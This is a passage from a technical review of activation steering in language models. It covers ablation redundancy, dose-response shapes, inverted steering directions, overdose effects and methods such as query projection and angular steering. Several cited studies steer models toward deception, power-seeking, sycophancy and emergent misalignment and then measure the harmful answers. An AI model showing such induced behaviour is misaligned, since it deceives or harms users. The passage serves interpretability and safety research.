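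Jiang explains the result with a two-number example. Suppose the model stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second copy without loss. If the model reads the first copy, its performance collapses even though the information is still there. If it reads the second, its performance doesn't change, even though it may need y. Removing one direction therefore tests whether changing one coordinate harms the model's performance, not whether the model needs the information.

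Both patterns appeared. In the bracket task, removing one direction cost the models close to a third of their accuracy while the new probe performed as well as before. In the other two tasks it cost at most 4.9 percent. (An appendix gives larger losses for the odd-or-even task, 19 percent in one architecture and 32 percent in another, so it is uncertain how harmless those removals were. The recovery of the new probes does not depend on this.)

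Removing random directions with about the same variance as the probe's direction barely affected performance, so the damage in the bracket task was specific to the probe's direction. A control of this kind shows that the model depends on a direction, but it cannot show that removing the direction has removed the information.

For a stricter test, Jiang removed the probe's direction, trained a new probe, removed its direction too, and continued until no linear probe could beat chance or the number of removed directions reached a limit. The comparison was with a random set of the same number of directions. The figures below give the share of the model's accuracy above chance that each removal cost:

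| Task and model | Directions removed | Loss from probe directions | Loss from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-or-even and rearrangement, 9 of 10 task–model pairs | Up to 100 of 128 | 0.78–0.98 | 0.00–0.04 |
| Odd-or-even, small Mamba | Up to 100 of 128 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Brackets, small transformer | 32 of 128 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Brackets, small LSTM | 32 of 128 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Odd-or-even, Pythia-160M | Up to 256 of 768 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
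| Odd-or-even, Mamba-130M | Up to 256 of 768 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Mamba and the LSTM are alternatives to the transformer. The last two rows are pretrained language models that Jiang fine-tuned for the task. Most of the performance depended on information that had looked unimportant when Jiang removed one direction.

The stricter test removes only what a linear probe can detect, and often not all of that. In the pretrained models, probe accuracy fell to chance before the limit in only 4 of 16 cases. Results also varied widely between training runs. In one run of the small Mamba model, removing 23 directions left a new probe at 51.4 percent accuracy, where chance is 50, and the model still solved the task. These are small models tracking exact answers, so the degree of redundancy could be quite different for a trait such as flattery in a large chatbot.

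For steering, Jiang's argument weakens a negative result more than a positive one. If removing a direction has no effect, the model may be using another copy of the information. If the behaviour does weaken, the model evidently relies on that direction. This matters because adding a vector changes that direction and leaves other copies alone. But those copies still carry the original value, which may be another reason for addition to fail. Training a second probe takes little compute and would show whether such copies exist.

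### The criticism from neuroscience

Neuroscientists had a similar argument once they could switch chosen brain cells on and off with light. Papers began to describe groups of neurons as "necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour. In logic, the phrase gives the exact conditions under which something holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses the traditional definition of a Cockney as an example: all those born within the sound of the Bow Bells, and nobody else, are Cockneys. Experiments on neurons rarely establish the complete conditions for a behaviour.

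In 2018, the biologists Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara proposed replacing "necessary" and "sufficient" with "indispensable" and "inducing". They objected mainly to "sufficient", because activating a neuron may trigger a behaviour without being enough to carry it out (quoted in Neurocritic, 2018, *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons*). Grace Lindsay makes the same point in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited*, using the example of mouse cries, which also require lungs and vocal cords. More seriously, a stimulated brain region acts through other regions, and experimenters seldom know what state those are in. Lindsay calls sufficiency "always a conditional claim", since a slightly different experiment may put those other regions in a different state and lead to the opposite conclusion.

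Anderson and Sternberg reply that geneticists have long used "necessary" and "sufficient" as shorthand for the results of two experiments, one that removes a gene's function and one that increases it. They accept that a redundant gene can be sufficient without being necessary, and that a gene that works only in combination with others can be necessary without being sufficient. They also acknowledge that when the experiments affect a whole population of neurons, different neurons may produce the two results. Their defence is reasonable as long as readers remember the conditions of each experiment, but a phrase such as "the direction for sycophancy" makes those conditions easy to forget.

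Anderson and Sternberg's petrol comparison supports their case for testing both removal and increase. A car stops without petrol and also without a working accelerator, so the two can be distinguished only by increasing each one, not by removing it. They add that changing gear also alters the car's power, but in steps, so a control need not be smooth.

The effect of removing something can also depend on how long the removal lasts. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, trained 13 mice to detect faint visual patterns and then silenced their primary visual cortex. Silencing it on a third of trials severely impaired the mice. Silencing it throughout each session also severely impaired them at first, but by the first full day their performance had largely recovered. The impairment returned when the experimenters went back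 to silencing it on a third of trials.

Quintana and colleagues conclude that the mice normally use this region to detect the patterns but can switch to other regions. Both removal results were needed to show this. A language model with fixed weights cannot relearn a task during a test, but its backup heads can compensate within a single run, so the results of even a brief ablation may reflect a model that has partly recovered.

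## Does the effect rise steadily with the dose?

On the graded-control view, a larger dose should never produce less of the concept. Experimenters can check this at three levels: the probability of one word, the combined probability of all the concept's words, and the behaviour shown in the generated text. One word's probability usually rises and then falls, even when steering works as intended, while the combined probability can rise at every dose in the same model. Researchers have found curves of several shapes for generated text, the level that matters most to people who use the method.

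### One word and the whole concept

In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, nearly every word, including nearly every word of the target concept, gains probability up to one particular dose and loses it afterwards (Theorem 3.3). The exceptions are the concept words with the highest log-odds, whose probability keeps rising as the dose increases, and the words with the lowest log-odds, whose probability keeps falling.

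The formula given earlier puts each word's peak at the dose where the average log-odds M̄ passes the word's own M. There is only one such dose because

dM̄/dα = Var(M)

A variance can't be negative, so M̄ rises with the dose towards the largest M in the vocabulary, taking each value along the way only once.

The four-word example shows how different the levels can look:

| | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
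|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept word with M = 2 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Concept word with M = 1 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Concept total | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Word with M = 1 against the word with M = −1 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

As the dose rises past about 1, the model expresses the concept more and more, but with a different word. An experimenter who tracked only the word with M = 1 would wrongly conclude that steering stops working at that dose.

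The last row compares two words the way a multiple-choice score compares two answers. Steering multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^(α(M₁ − M₂)), so in the simplified model this score can only move in one direction as α increases. It keeps rising from α = 1 to α = 3 while both words become rarer. A two-answer test can therefore produce a smooth curve even when the model would no longer write either answer.

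To test the theorem on real models, Taimeskhanov and colleagues took the eight most probable next tokens at a coefficient of 200 and tracked their probabilities across coefficients from zero to 200. Across models and concepts, most of these probabilities rose and then fell, while a few tokens came to dominate. The pattern held when the researchers scaled the vectors to length one, steered only the last token, or built the vectors from ten prompts per set. Most of the leading tokens fit the concept, such as "murderous" for evil and "brilliant" for sycophancy, though fewer did when the researchers steered at early layers.

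When the researchers steered at the final layer, the tokens that came to dominate were the ones with the most extreme log-odds, as the simplified model predicts, but at intermediate layers they generally were not. This mismatch is understandable, because the simplified model has no layers after the steered one.

### Fifty behaviours in generated text

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found that behaviour did not rise and level off with the dose, although the S-shaped curve for the concept's total probability would suggest that it should. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours: personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, archetypes such as pirates, public figures such as Marie Curie, and matters of style such as double spacing. They added a difference of means at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 gave each answer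 separate scores from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

Trait expression rose at small steering coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell steeply as the coefficient grew, approaching zero at the largest coefficients. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting and style, gained from stronger steering.

Because coherence fell throughout, the downward half of the inverted U is hard to interpret. A judge can't detect much of a pirate persona in incoherent text, so the trait score may have dropped only because the text broke down. That would also explain the exceptions, since incoherent text can still be double-spaced. The study shows that more steering eventually gives less of the trait, but not that this happens while the text is still readable.

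The result also depends on the doses tested, most of which seem to be above the one where the trait score peaks. Even the smallest coefficient added the full average difference between the two sets of prompts, and for most behaviours the score fell overall as the dose increased.

The ranking of the groups is less reliable than the overall shape of the dose-response curve. In the dose experiment, archetypes reached higher peaks than personality traits, but when Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting, steered personality traits averaged 90.8 and steered archetypes averaged 67.1.

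### An agent that can ask or act

An agent's actions are easy to count, which makes them a more precise measure than judged traits. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token. The model had tools for running code, searching the web, reading files, writing files and asking the user a question. It worked through 50 scenarios in each of 36 conditions, one unsteered and 35 steered, for a total of 1,800 runs.

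Yap built vectors for five traits by training classifiers on sparse-autoencoder features and converting them into directions in the residual stream. These are the results for autonomy and eagerness to use tools, with the vector added at every token:

| Vector and coefficient | Questions to the user per run | Other tool calls per run | Runs with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
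| Autonomy, 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| Autonomy, 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| Autonomy, 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| Autonomy, 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Tool use, 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 52% |
| Tool use, 2 | 0.34 | 1.48 | 58% |
| Tool use, 3 | 0.26 | 4.00 | 26% |

Yap describes the autonomy curve as a smooth inverted U, but a plateau followed by a sudden collapse would fit the data equally well. The other tool calls rise and then vanish, but the drop from 2.10 to 1.92 is too small to distinguish from chance, and Yap tested no doses between 3 and 5.

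For tool use, Yap reports a "phase transition", in which intermediate doses make the model worse before a higher dose makes it better. The share of runs with no tool call follows this pattern, rising from 38 to 58 percent and then falling to 26, but the average number of other tool calls in the same runs rises at every step. The initial worsening is only ten runs out of 50, about two standard errors if the runs are independent, while the later improvement is larger and more convincing.

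A few runs that made dozens of calls each probably raised the average to 4.00 at a coefficient of 3. The average nearly tripled between coefficients of 2 and 3, but the standardised effect size fell from 0.63 to 0.39, which implies a standard deviation of about 13 calls per run. Web searches made up 88 percent of all tool calls at a coefficient of 3. Yap did not test this vector at a higher coefficient, so it is unknown whether the new behaviour is stable or close to collapse.

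With the vectors for persistence and risk calibration (a willingness to try new or uncertain approaches), the model asked fewer questions as the dose rose but didn't replace them with other actions. Yap calls this pure suppression. In the risk-calibration condition that Yap singles out, 70 percent of runs contained no tool call.

One of Yap's secondary measures would have hidden this failure. It counts a run as autonomous if the model never asks the user a question, so a model that has stopped using tools altogether still counts as fully autonomous. The measure is at its maximum at a coefficient of 5. It also makes the persistence and risk-calibration vectors appear to raise autonomy more than the autonomy vector does, with effect sizes of 1.29 each against 0.94.

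### Steering only while the model writes

Yap also added the autonomy vector only at the tokens the model generated. At coefficients of 1 and 2, the model made 0.42 and 0.32 other tool calls per run, close to the 0.30 it made without steering. At a coefficient of 2, it made 1.16 such calls when Yap steered only the prompt and 2.10 when he steered every token. He concludes that the processing of the prompt determines whether this model asks or acts.

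The model's design may contribute. Three quarters of its layers are recurrent, meaning they carry forward a compressed summary of the text so far instead of looking back at each earlier token. Yap suggests that this summary preserves the decision. The finding may not apply to ordinary transformers, since Panickssery and colleagues changed Llama 2's behaviour by adding a vector only after the user's prompt.

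Yap's phrase "zero effect" is also too strong. At a coefficient of 2, questions to the user fell from 1.04 to 0.74 per run, about a third of the fall with steering at every token, though 50 runs are too few to distinguish a change of that size from chance. Steering every token also produced more tool calls than steering the prompt alone, so the generated tokens may matter once the prompt has been steered. Still, steering the wrong tokens can produce a nearly flat dose-response curve, even if the same vector works well on other tokens.

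### Directions that work backwards

Adding Yap's deference vector made the model ask the user fewer questions, which counts as less deference on his measure. The measure may be at fault, because the vector came from prompts about taking instructions literally and not challenging the user. A model that does as it is told may ask fewer questions.

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found reversals that are harder to explain away. They worked mainly with attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer, whose outputs the layer combines and adds to the residual stream. For each head, they computed a difference of means between examples with and without a concept. They kept only directions that detected the concept well, usually with an AUC of at least 0.85. (AUC is the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher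 along the direction than a random example without it, so 0.5 is guessing.)

They then steered one head at a time with more than 40 coefficients between −200 and 200, discarding coefficients that degraded the output. In some heads, adding the direction steadily reduced the concept and subtracting it steadily increased it. One such direction, for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B, had an AUC of 0.97. The multiple-choice score fell with every increase in the coefficient, with a total effect of 0.5. They found such inverted directions for all five concepts they tried in each of three models.

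To see how common they are, Torop and colleagues counted every steady effect in Gemma 3 12B. An effect counted as steady if the rank correlation between coefficient and score was at least 0.8 in size:

| Place and direction of the effect | Directions tested | Effect at least 0.1 | At least 0.3 | At least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, intended way | 529 | 95 | 52 | 32 |
| Attention heads, wrong way | 529 | 85 | 42 | 21 |
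| Residual stream, intended way | 91 | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| Residual stream, wrong way | 91 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Inverted directions were almost as common as normal ones in attention heads, but rare and weak in the residual stream, where most steering takes place. A bigger worry for ordinary steering is that 74 of the 91 residual-stream directions had no steady effect of even 0.1 either way, although all of them could detect the concept.

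A clue to the reversal appears in later heads before the model has written anything. Adding a normal vector to one head increases the concept's projection in later heads that also detect the concept, whereas adding an inverted vector reduces it, as if the concept were absent. The sign of this change correctly classified 82 percent of 90 selected vectors as normal or inverted. Torop and colleagues call it a correlate of the reversal, not its cause. One possible cause, which they did not test, is that some heads become active when the concept is present and suppress it. The output of such a head would reliably indicate the concept but also reduce it.

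The reversal also appears in free text, not just in multiple-choice answers. A common method steers many of the most discriminating heads at once, all with the same sign. Torop and colleagues flipped the sign for heads that appeared inverted in the later response, and a judge model scored the resulting free text. Flipping improved 27 of 30 results, by 0.9 to 138 percent. Without it, some heads had counteracted others, which could flatten a dose-response curve even if every head responded steadily to its own dose.

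### Shapes that come from the measurement

Some inverted-U curves come from the scoring method alone. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) scores text from 0 to 2 on concept, fluency and relevance, then takes the harmonic mean, which is zero if any score is zero. Suppose the concept scores 0, 1, 2 and 2 at four rising doses, while fluency and relevance each score 2, 2, 1 and 0. The combined score is then 0, 1.5, 1.2 and 0, which peaks at the second dose even though the concept score never falls. A combined score is useful for choosing a dose, but a peak in it is not evidence that steering lacks graded control over the concept.

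Leaving out degraded text can hide the falling part of an inverted U, so the same sweep might look like a steady rise in one paper and an inverted U in another. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) excludes degraded conditions from its sycophancy curves, including some at coefficients of ±500 in Qwen. This is reasonable for a study of coherent behaviour. *Steer Like the LLM* avoids the problem by plotting trait scores against coherence. Some of its curves include a stretch where both fall, which the paper interprets as a sign that the dose is too large.

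The form of the test can even reverse the effect. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about social norms in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then reassigned the letters and steered with the same vectors. Averaged over four models, steering mostly shifted answers toward the letter that had originally carried the intended meaning. Under two of the five new assignments, it shifted answers slightly away from that meaning. But steering followed the meaning more than the letter in Qwen, and also on average across the models on another dataset.

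Gao and colleagues also tested Panickssery and colleagues' published vectors in Llama 2. For sycophancy, a coefficient of +1 lowered the multiple-choice score. In a separate free-text test with its own doses and scale, steering raised the judges' ratings by 1.11 points (95 percent interval 0.57 to 1.75). For refusal, steering raised the multiple-choice score substantially but did not clearly change the free text. Raj also found that steering up increased sycophancy but not refusal in free text from other models. The small dip in sycophancy that Panickssery and colleagues recorded at +1 may therefore come from the multiple-choice format.

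The choice of judge seems to matter less for the shape of the curve. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) had three judge models score the same replies from Gemma 3 27B. Their average concept scores were 59.2, 47.7 and 40.1, but they agreed on which layers and coefficients gave more of the concept. A misleading judging prompt can still distort a curve, as it did for evil in Gemma 3 1B.

Small samples can make a dose-response curve appear to bend where the true curve does not. With 50 runs per dose and a behaviour that occurs about half the time, two doses must differ by roughly 20 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. On a plateau, where the true rate is the same at every dose, random variation would put the results from five doses in rising order only once in 120 times. Small dips near the top of a curve are therefore expected even when the true response rises steadily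 and then levels off.

A sweep with widely spaced doses can miss a rise altogether. In *Same recipe, different curves*, the blogger bamdad steered three models towards formal language. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect peaked at a relative dose of about 0.05 and reversed as the text broke down. In Llama 3.1 8B, it kept growing up to 0.197, the last dose at which the text stayed coherent. A sweep that began at 0.1 would have missed Qwen's peak, and someone who assumed every model had a peak could have stopped too early in Llama.

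The flat formality curve in Mistral 7B seems to reflect an unstable vector rather than resistance to steering. When bamdad rebuilt the vector from different subsets of the data, the cosine similarities between the versions were −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69. A direction that reverses from one subset to the next can't reliably control formality. The sentiment vector for the same model was stable, with a similarity of 0.95, and it worked. According to bamdad, more data would not fix the formality vector, but the check used only 70 percent of the 69 example pairs. At that share, Qwen's similarity also fell to 0.64, from 0.97 with 90 percent.

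An imprecise vector can also move the peak. When Bas and Novak steered towards a vegan persona, vectors built from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while those built from more kept improving at higher ones. This may be because averaging fewer examples leaves more error, which makes the vector longer. Suppose the true difference of means has length 5 and the differences between individual pairs of examples scatter around it by a typical length of 50. Averaging n pairs leaves an error of length about 50/√n, which is 10 for 25 pairs and 1 for 2,500. If the error is perpendicular to the true difference, the vectors have lengths of about 11.2 and 5.1.

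Both vectors push equally far along the concept direction at any given coefficient, but the imprecise one disturbs the model more. If the text breaks down once the added vector reaches a length of 50, the coefficient can go up to 4.5 for the imprecise vector and 9.8 for the better one. The better vector can therefore push more than twice as far before the text fails.

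## What happens when the dose is too large

As the dose grows too large, the output usually gets worse gradually. The first signs are side effects, such as the drop in mathematical accuracy that Raj found at doses chosen to do little harm on other tests. The text still reads well at this stage, so a fluency score does not reflect the damage.

At larger doses, the model's output becomes less relevant to the prompt. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards power-seeking while it worked on school mathematics problems. The steered model often ignored quantities in the problem and replied that information was missing. In one case it wrote that the price of a pizza was not provided, although the prompt gave it.

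At still higher doses, the text repeats itself, and eventually it stops depending on the prompt. These stages can overlap or occur out of order. For example, the Llama replies that Raj excluded as unfinished came from doses that had only slightly lowered the model's accuracy on his three tests.

### Why the prompt drops out

Proposition 4.1 of Taimeskhanov and colleagues explains the last stage, and unlike their other theorems it applies to a real transformer. After steering, the final vector at a token position is

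h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is the sum of everything the later layers add. Each of those layers normalises its input, so the size of its output has a fixed limit however long the stream becomes. R(α) is therefore bounded, while αv grows without limit.

The model also normalises the final vector before computing the logits. The usual method, RMSNorm, replaces a vector x of d numbers with √d · x/‖x‖ and then multiplies each entry by a fixed weight. This discards the length of x, so only the proportions between its parts matter. As α grows, the logits approach those that v would give alone.

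Suppose the stream has length 100, v has length 5, and the later layers can add a combined length of at most 300. At α = 10, the added vector has length 50, and everything else can total up to 400. At α = 1,000, the added vector has length 5,000, and everything else is at most 8 percent of that. At α = 10,000, everything else is less than 1 percent of the added vector's length.

In the limit, the model gives the same next-token probabilities after every prompt and at every steered position. If it always picks the likeliest token, it repeats that token for ever. If it samples, it writes a string of unrelated draws from one fixed list. Outputs such as the "E E E E" of the Eiffel Tower experiment look like an approach to this limit. (The result holds position by position, so it does not cover positions where the experimenter adds nothing.)

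The list may still fit the concept, as most of the leading tokens did at a coefficient of 200, but a vector that steers well at moderate doses can also have an unrelated list. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) passed several refusal vectors directly through the model's output matrix to see which tokens each one promoted. One vector that worked in Gemma 2 2B promoted "httphttps" and the Italian word "disambiguazione". Words such as "forbidden" appeared only when the researchers first passed the vector through the matrices of particular attention heads. Such a vector steers well because of what later layers do with it. At a very large dose, the vector itself outweighs those layers' contribution, and Proposition 4.1 implies that the model would write the unrelated tokens.

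### The cost in cross-entropy

Cross-entropy measures the damage on ordinary text. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a rise of 0.01 nats raises perplexity by about 1 percent.

Theorem 3.8 gives the cost of a small dose in the simplified model:

rise in cross-entropy ≈ ½ α² × (average variance of M)

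M is each token's log-odds, as before. The variance is over next tokens, weighted by their unsteered probabilities, and the average is over contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. There is no linear term in α because training has already minimized the loss, so a small step in any direction barely changes it. The increase in loss then grows with the square of the step.

In the four-word example, M has a variance of 1.69:

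| α | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept total (0.20 without steering) | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exact rise in cross-entropy, nats | 0.0089 | 0.037 | 1.09 | 3.63 | 9.32 |
| Rise according to the square law | 0.0085 | 0.034 | 0.85 | 3.38 | 13.52 |

A dose of 0.1 does about 0.009 nats of damage, and doubling the dose roughly quadruples the damage. Raising the dose from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the damage by more than 120 but the gain in the concept's probability by only 12. Small doses therefore do little damage for what they achieve, and most of the damage comes from pushing the concept's probability close to 1.

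Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. This is true for text like the training data, because the model is already at its best on such text, but it may not be true for a particular test. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering slightly improved performance on some unrelated tests.

The square law holds only near zero. At larger doses in the simplified model, the cross-entropy approaches a straight line, rising by about 2.9 nats per unit of α in this example, and never levels off. In real transformers, normalisation means that the output almost stops changing with the dose when the dose is large, so the cross-entropy must level off.

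Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured how loss changed with steering dose on a million tokens of web text. The curve was U-shaped around zero and flattened at large doses of either sign. The loss levels off when the prompt has almost no influence left, so a plateau doesn't mean that the model tolerates the dose. MMLU scores also fell as the researchers steered further towards evil.

### An inverted U from normalisation alone

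An earlier example showed how normalisation can make a concept word's lead peak and then shrink. A behaviour can rise and fall in the same way, without any loss of coherence, if it needs two ingredients at once. Suppose its strength is the product of their sizes after normalisation. Steering supplies the first ingredient, with size α. The prompt supplies the second, with size 1, and the rest of the stream has length 3 in other directions. The whole vector then has length √(α² + 1 + 9), so the product is

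α/√(α² + 10) × 1/√(α² + 10) = α/(α² + 10)

| α | 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the behaviour | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Without normalisation, the product would equal α and rise without limit. With normalisation, the added vector eventually displaces the second ingredient, so a dose of 10 gives no more of the behaviour than a dose of 1.

The peak comes at α = √10, where the added vector is the same length as the rest of the stream, a relative dose of 1. In most of the models Liu tested, the text collapsed at average relative doses of 1.4 to 1.8, so a behaviour of this kind could start to decline while the replies were still readable.

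This invented example offers a possible explanation for the inverted U that does not depend on a judge missing the trait in broken text. A researcher could test it by adding both ingredients at the same time. In the example, adding equal amounts of both makes the product rise steadily towards 0.5.

### How to count incoherent answers

Once some answers are incoherent, the shape of the curve depends on how the experimenter counts them. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to compare ways of counting. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour in a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, here insecure code. The steering vectors were the average activations of a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B minus those of the original model on the same prompts.

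The researchers added these vectors to the original model at each of its first 16 layers and gave it 313 harmful requests. One judge assessed whether each answer was harmful, and another scored its coherence from 0 to 100, with anything above 50 counting as coherent. At strength 1, all 313 answers were coherent, and the average coherence score was 94. At strength 3, 63 answers were coherent and the average was 26. At strength 5, 4 answers were coherent and the average was 4. One incoherent answer at strength 3 began with the same formatting marker four times, and one at strength 5 was almost empty.

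The numbers of answers that were both coherent and harmful were 1, 40 and 0. Three ways of treating the incoherent answers give three different curves:

| Treatment of incoherent answers | Strength 1 | Strength 3 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them in the total, as not showing the behaviour | 0.3% (1 of 313) | 12.8% (40 of 313) | 0% (0 of 313) |
| Drop them | 0.3% (1 of 313) | 63.5% (40 of 63) | 0% (0 of 4) |
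| Score them as the behaviour | 0.3% (1 of 313) | 92.7% (290 of 313) | 98.7% (309 of 313) |

Cao and colleagues used the first method, which gives the right figure for someone who wants to know how often steering produces a usable answer of the given kind. Their figures were 8.6 percent at strength 2 and 37.4 percent at strength 2.5, and the curve is an inverted U that peaks at 2.5.

Dropping the incoherent answers makes the effect at strength 3 look five times larger. The filtered rate measures only what the model does when it still makes sense, and the remaining answers may come from unusual prompts. At strength 5, the filtered rate is almost uninformative, since 0 out of 4 is compatible with a true rate as high as 60 percent.

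The last row is hypothetical, but a lenient judge could come close to it, making a collapse look like a smooth rise towards 100 percent. Pinto's program fitted a misleading curve to one of his sweeps for the same reason, except that his measure fell as the text collapsed.

A result of zero harmful answers is also ambiguous. In a separate test, Cao and colleagues used vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code, at strength 3 in four middle layers. All 313 answers were coherent and none were harmful, so the vectors did not produce the behaviour. At strength 5, the result was zero because the model could barely produce an answer. Reporting the number of coherent answers at every dose is enough to distinguish the two cases.

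The same coefficient can also be an overdose in one set of layers and not in another. With the insecure-code vectors at strength 3, steering the first 16 layers produced answers that were both coherent and harmful 12.8 percent of the time. Steering the four middle layers produced such answers more often, but how much more is uncertain because the paper gives both 23 and 34 percent for what appears to be the same setting.

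### Can the damage be separated from the effect?

If steering damages a model through one mechanism and changes its behaviour through another, an experimenter might block the damage and keep the effect. Attention is a natural place to look for this separation, because each head uses separate vectors to determine where it reads and what it copies. The current position has a query vector, and every position it can read from has a key vector and a value vector. The dot products of the query with the keys determine how much weight each position gets, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

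Luo and colleagues studied steering that adds a vector r to the queries instead of to the residual stream. With strength λ, this changes the score of token j by

λ (r · k_j)/√d′

where k_j is the token's key and d′ is the number of entries in it. If every token's score changes by the same amount, the weights stay the same. Otherwise attention moves. Two tokens with equal scores each get a weight of 0.5, but if steering adds 2 to only one of the scores, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12.

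In ordinary tasks, an attention head concentrates on a few tokens. Fewer than 30 of about 250 context tokens received 80 percent of the attention. Steering moved attention from these tokens to less important ones, and did so more often as the steering strength λ increased. This could explain how a steered model overlooks a price stated in its prompt.

When the researchers tried to block every change in attention by removing the parts of r that lie along the main directions in which keys vary, the steering effect largely disappeared, even when those directions accounted for only 20 percent of the variation. They therefore removed only the parts that shift attention between important and unimportant tokens, and only in the 20 percent of heads most at risk, so attention could still move among the important tokens. They call this a key-orthogonal projection.

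These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The two behaviours have scores from 1 to 4, the other columns are percentages, and the last column but one averages four tests of general ability:

| Method | Power-seeking | Corrigibility | TruthfulQA | General ability | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 1.94 | 46.1 | 59.6 | 75.2 |
| Vector added to the residual stream | 2.49 | 2.79 | 76.8 | 20.3 | 14.0 |
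| Vector added to the queries | 2.55 | 3.22 | 66.1 | 26.6 | 22.5 |
| Queries, with the projection | 2.51 | 3.19 | 65.9 | 55.5 | 66.6 |

The projection kept more than 95 percent of the effect of ordinary query steering and cut the loss of general ability from 55 percent to 7 percent. When the model had to find a fact in a text of 16,000 tokens, its accuracy was 98 percent without steering, 73 percent with ordinary query steering and 88 percent with the projection.

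The comparison somewhat favours the new method. Luo and colleagues steered every layer and chose the strength that gave the largest effect on each behaviour, with no limit on side effects. A careful user of the ordinary methods would choose a smaller dose. However, the new method kept its advantage across the range of strengths they tried. At the highest strengths, ordinary query steering reduced general ability almost to zero for two behaviours, while general ability stayed fairly stable with the projected version.

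The result applies to vectors added to queries, which can affect the output only by changing the attention weights. A vector added to the residual stream also changes the keys, the values and the input to the rest of each layer. Luo and colleagues leave that case to future work.

Cheng and colleagues provide evidence about the residual stream, though only for refusal. At each generated token, they ran the model without steering, stored its attention weights, and then ran it with steering while forcing it to use the stored weights. In three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, this reduced the effect of steering by 8.8 percent on average (range 3 to 15 percent). Freezing the values instead reduced it by 64 percent. Most of the effect therefore came from changes in the information the attention heads copied, and very little from changes in which tokens they attended to.

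*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports similar evidence for a different behaviour. A vector trained to improve reasoning worked just as well when the experimenters added it after a layer's attention step as before it, so its effect did not need to pass through that layer's attention.

Together these findings suggest that holding the attention weights fixed, while letting the vector change what attention copies, could make steering the residual stream less damaging. Cheng and colleagues measured how much of the intended effect survived this change, but not how much it reduced the damage. If residual-stream steering does most of its harm through the values or the other parts of each layer, freezing the attention weights would not help much. Repeating their experiment with tests of general ability would show whether it does.

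### Rotation instead of addition

Another response to overdose is to rotate the residual stream while keeping its length fixed. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, argue that this suits models with RMSNorm, which discards length. After normalisation, adding a vector amounts to rotating the stream towards that vector by less than 180 degrees, and ablation amounts to rotating the stream until it is perpendicular to the concept direction. An angle also means the same thing at every layer, whereas a coefficient's size relative to the stream changes because the stream usually gets longer with depth.

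Their method rotates the stream only within a fixed plane containing the concept direction and one other. If a stream of length 100 has a component of length 30 in the plane, the rotation can at most point that whole component along the concept direction. The component outside the plane, with a length of about 95 (√(100² − 30²)), does not change. No setting can therefore overwhelm the information from the prompt, as adding a very large vector does.

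The protection also limits the effect of steering. In this example, the cosine between the stream and the concept cannot exceed 0.3, so steering could not produce a behaviour that needs a cosine of 0.32, as the switch from English to Chinese did in Liu's experiment.

Other methods rotate each token's activation until it has a chosen cosine with the concept direction, which allows much larger effects. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) describes the usual steps, which are to scale the activation to length one, rotate it, and restore its original length. The paper also points out that using one target cosine for every token changes the least relevant tokens most. With a target of 0.5, a token that starts at 0.45 turns by about 3 degrees, while an unrelated token that starts at 0.02 turns by 29. The paper instead sets each token's target in proportion to its existing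 alignment, whether positive or negative. This spares unrelated tokens but does little to introduce a concept where it is absent.

Keeping the length of the residual stream fixed does not prevent overdose either. In the experiments of Aparin and Gaintseva, described earlier, large rotations of the stream did less harm when they also lengthened it. They tried 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 times the original length, and at the largest angle, 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity in every comparison. Since 1.2 was the longest they tried, the best length may be greater.

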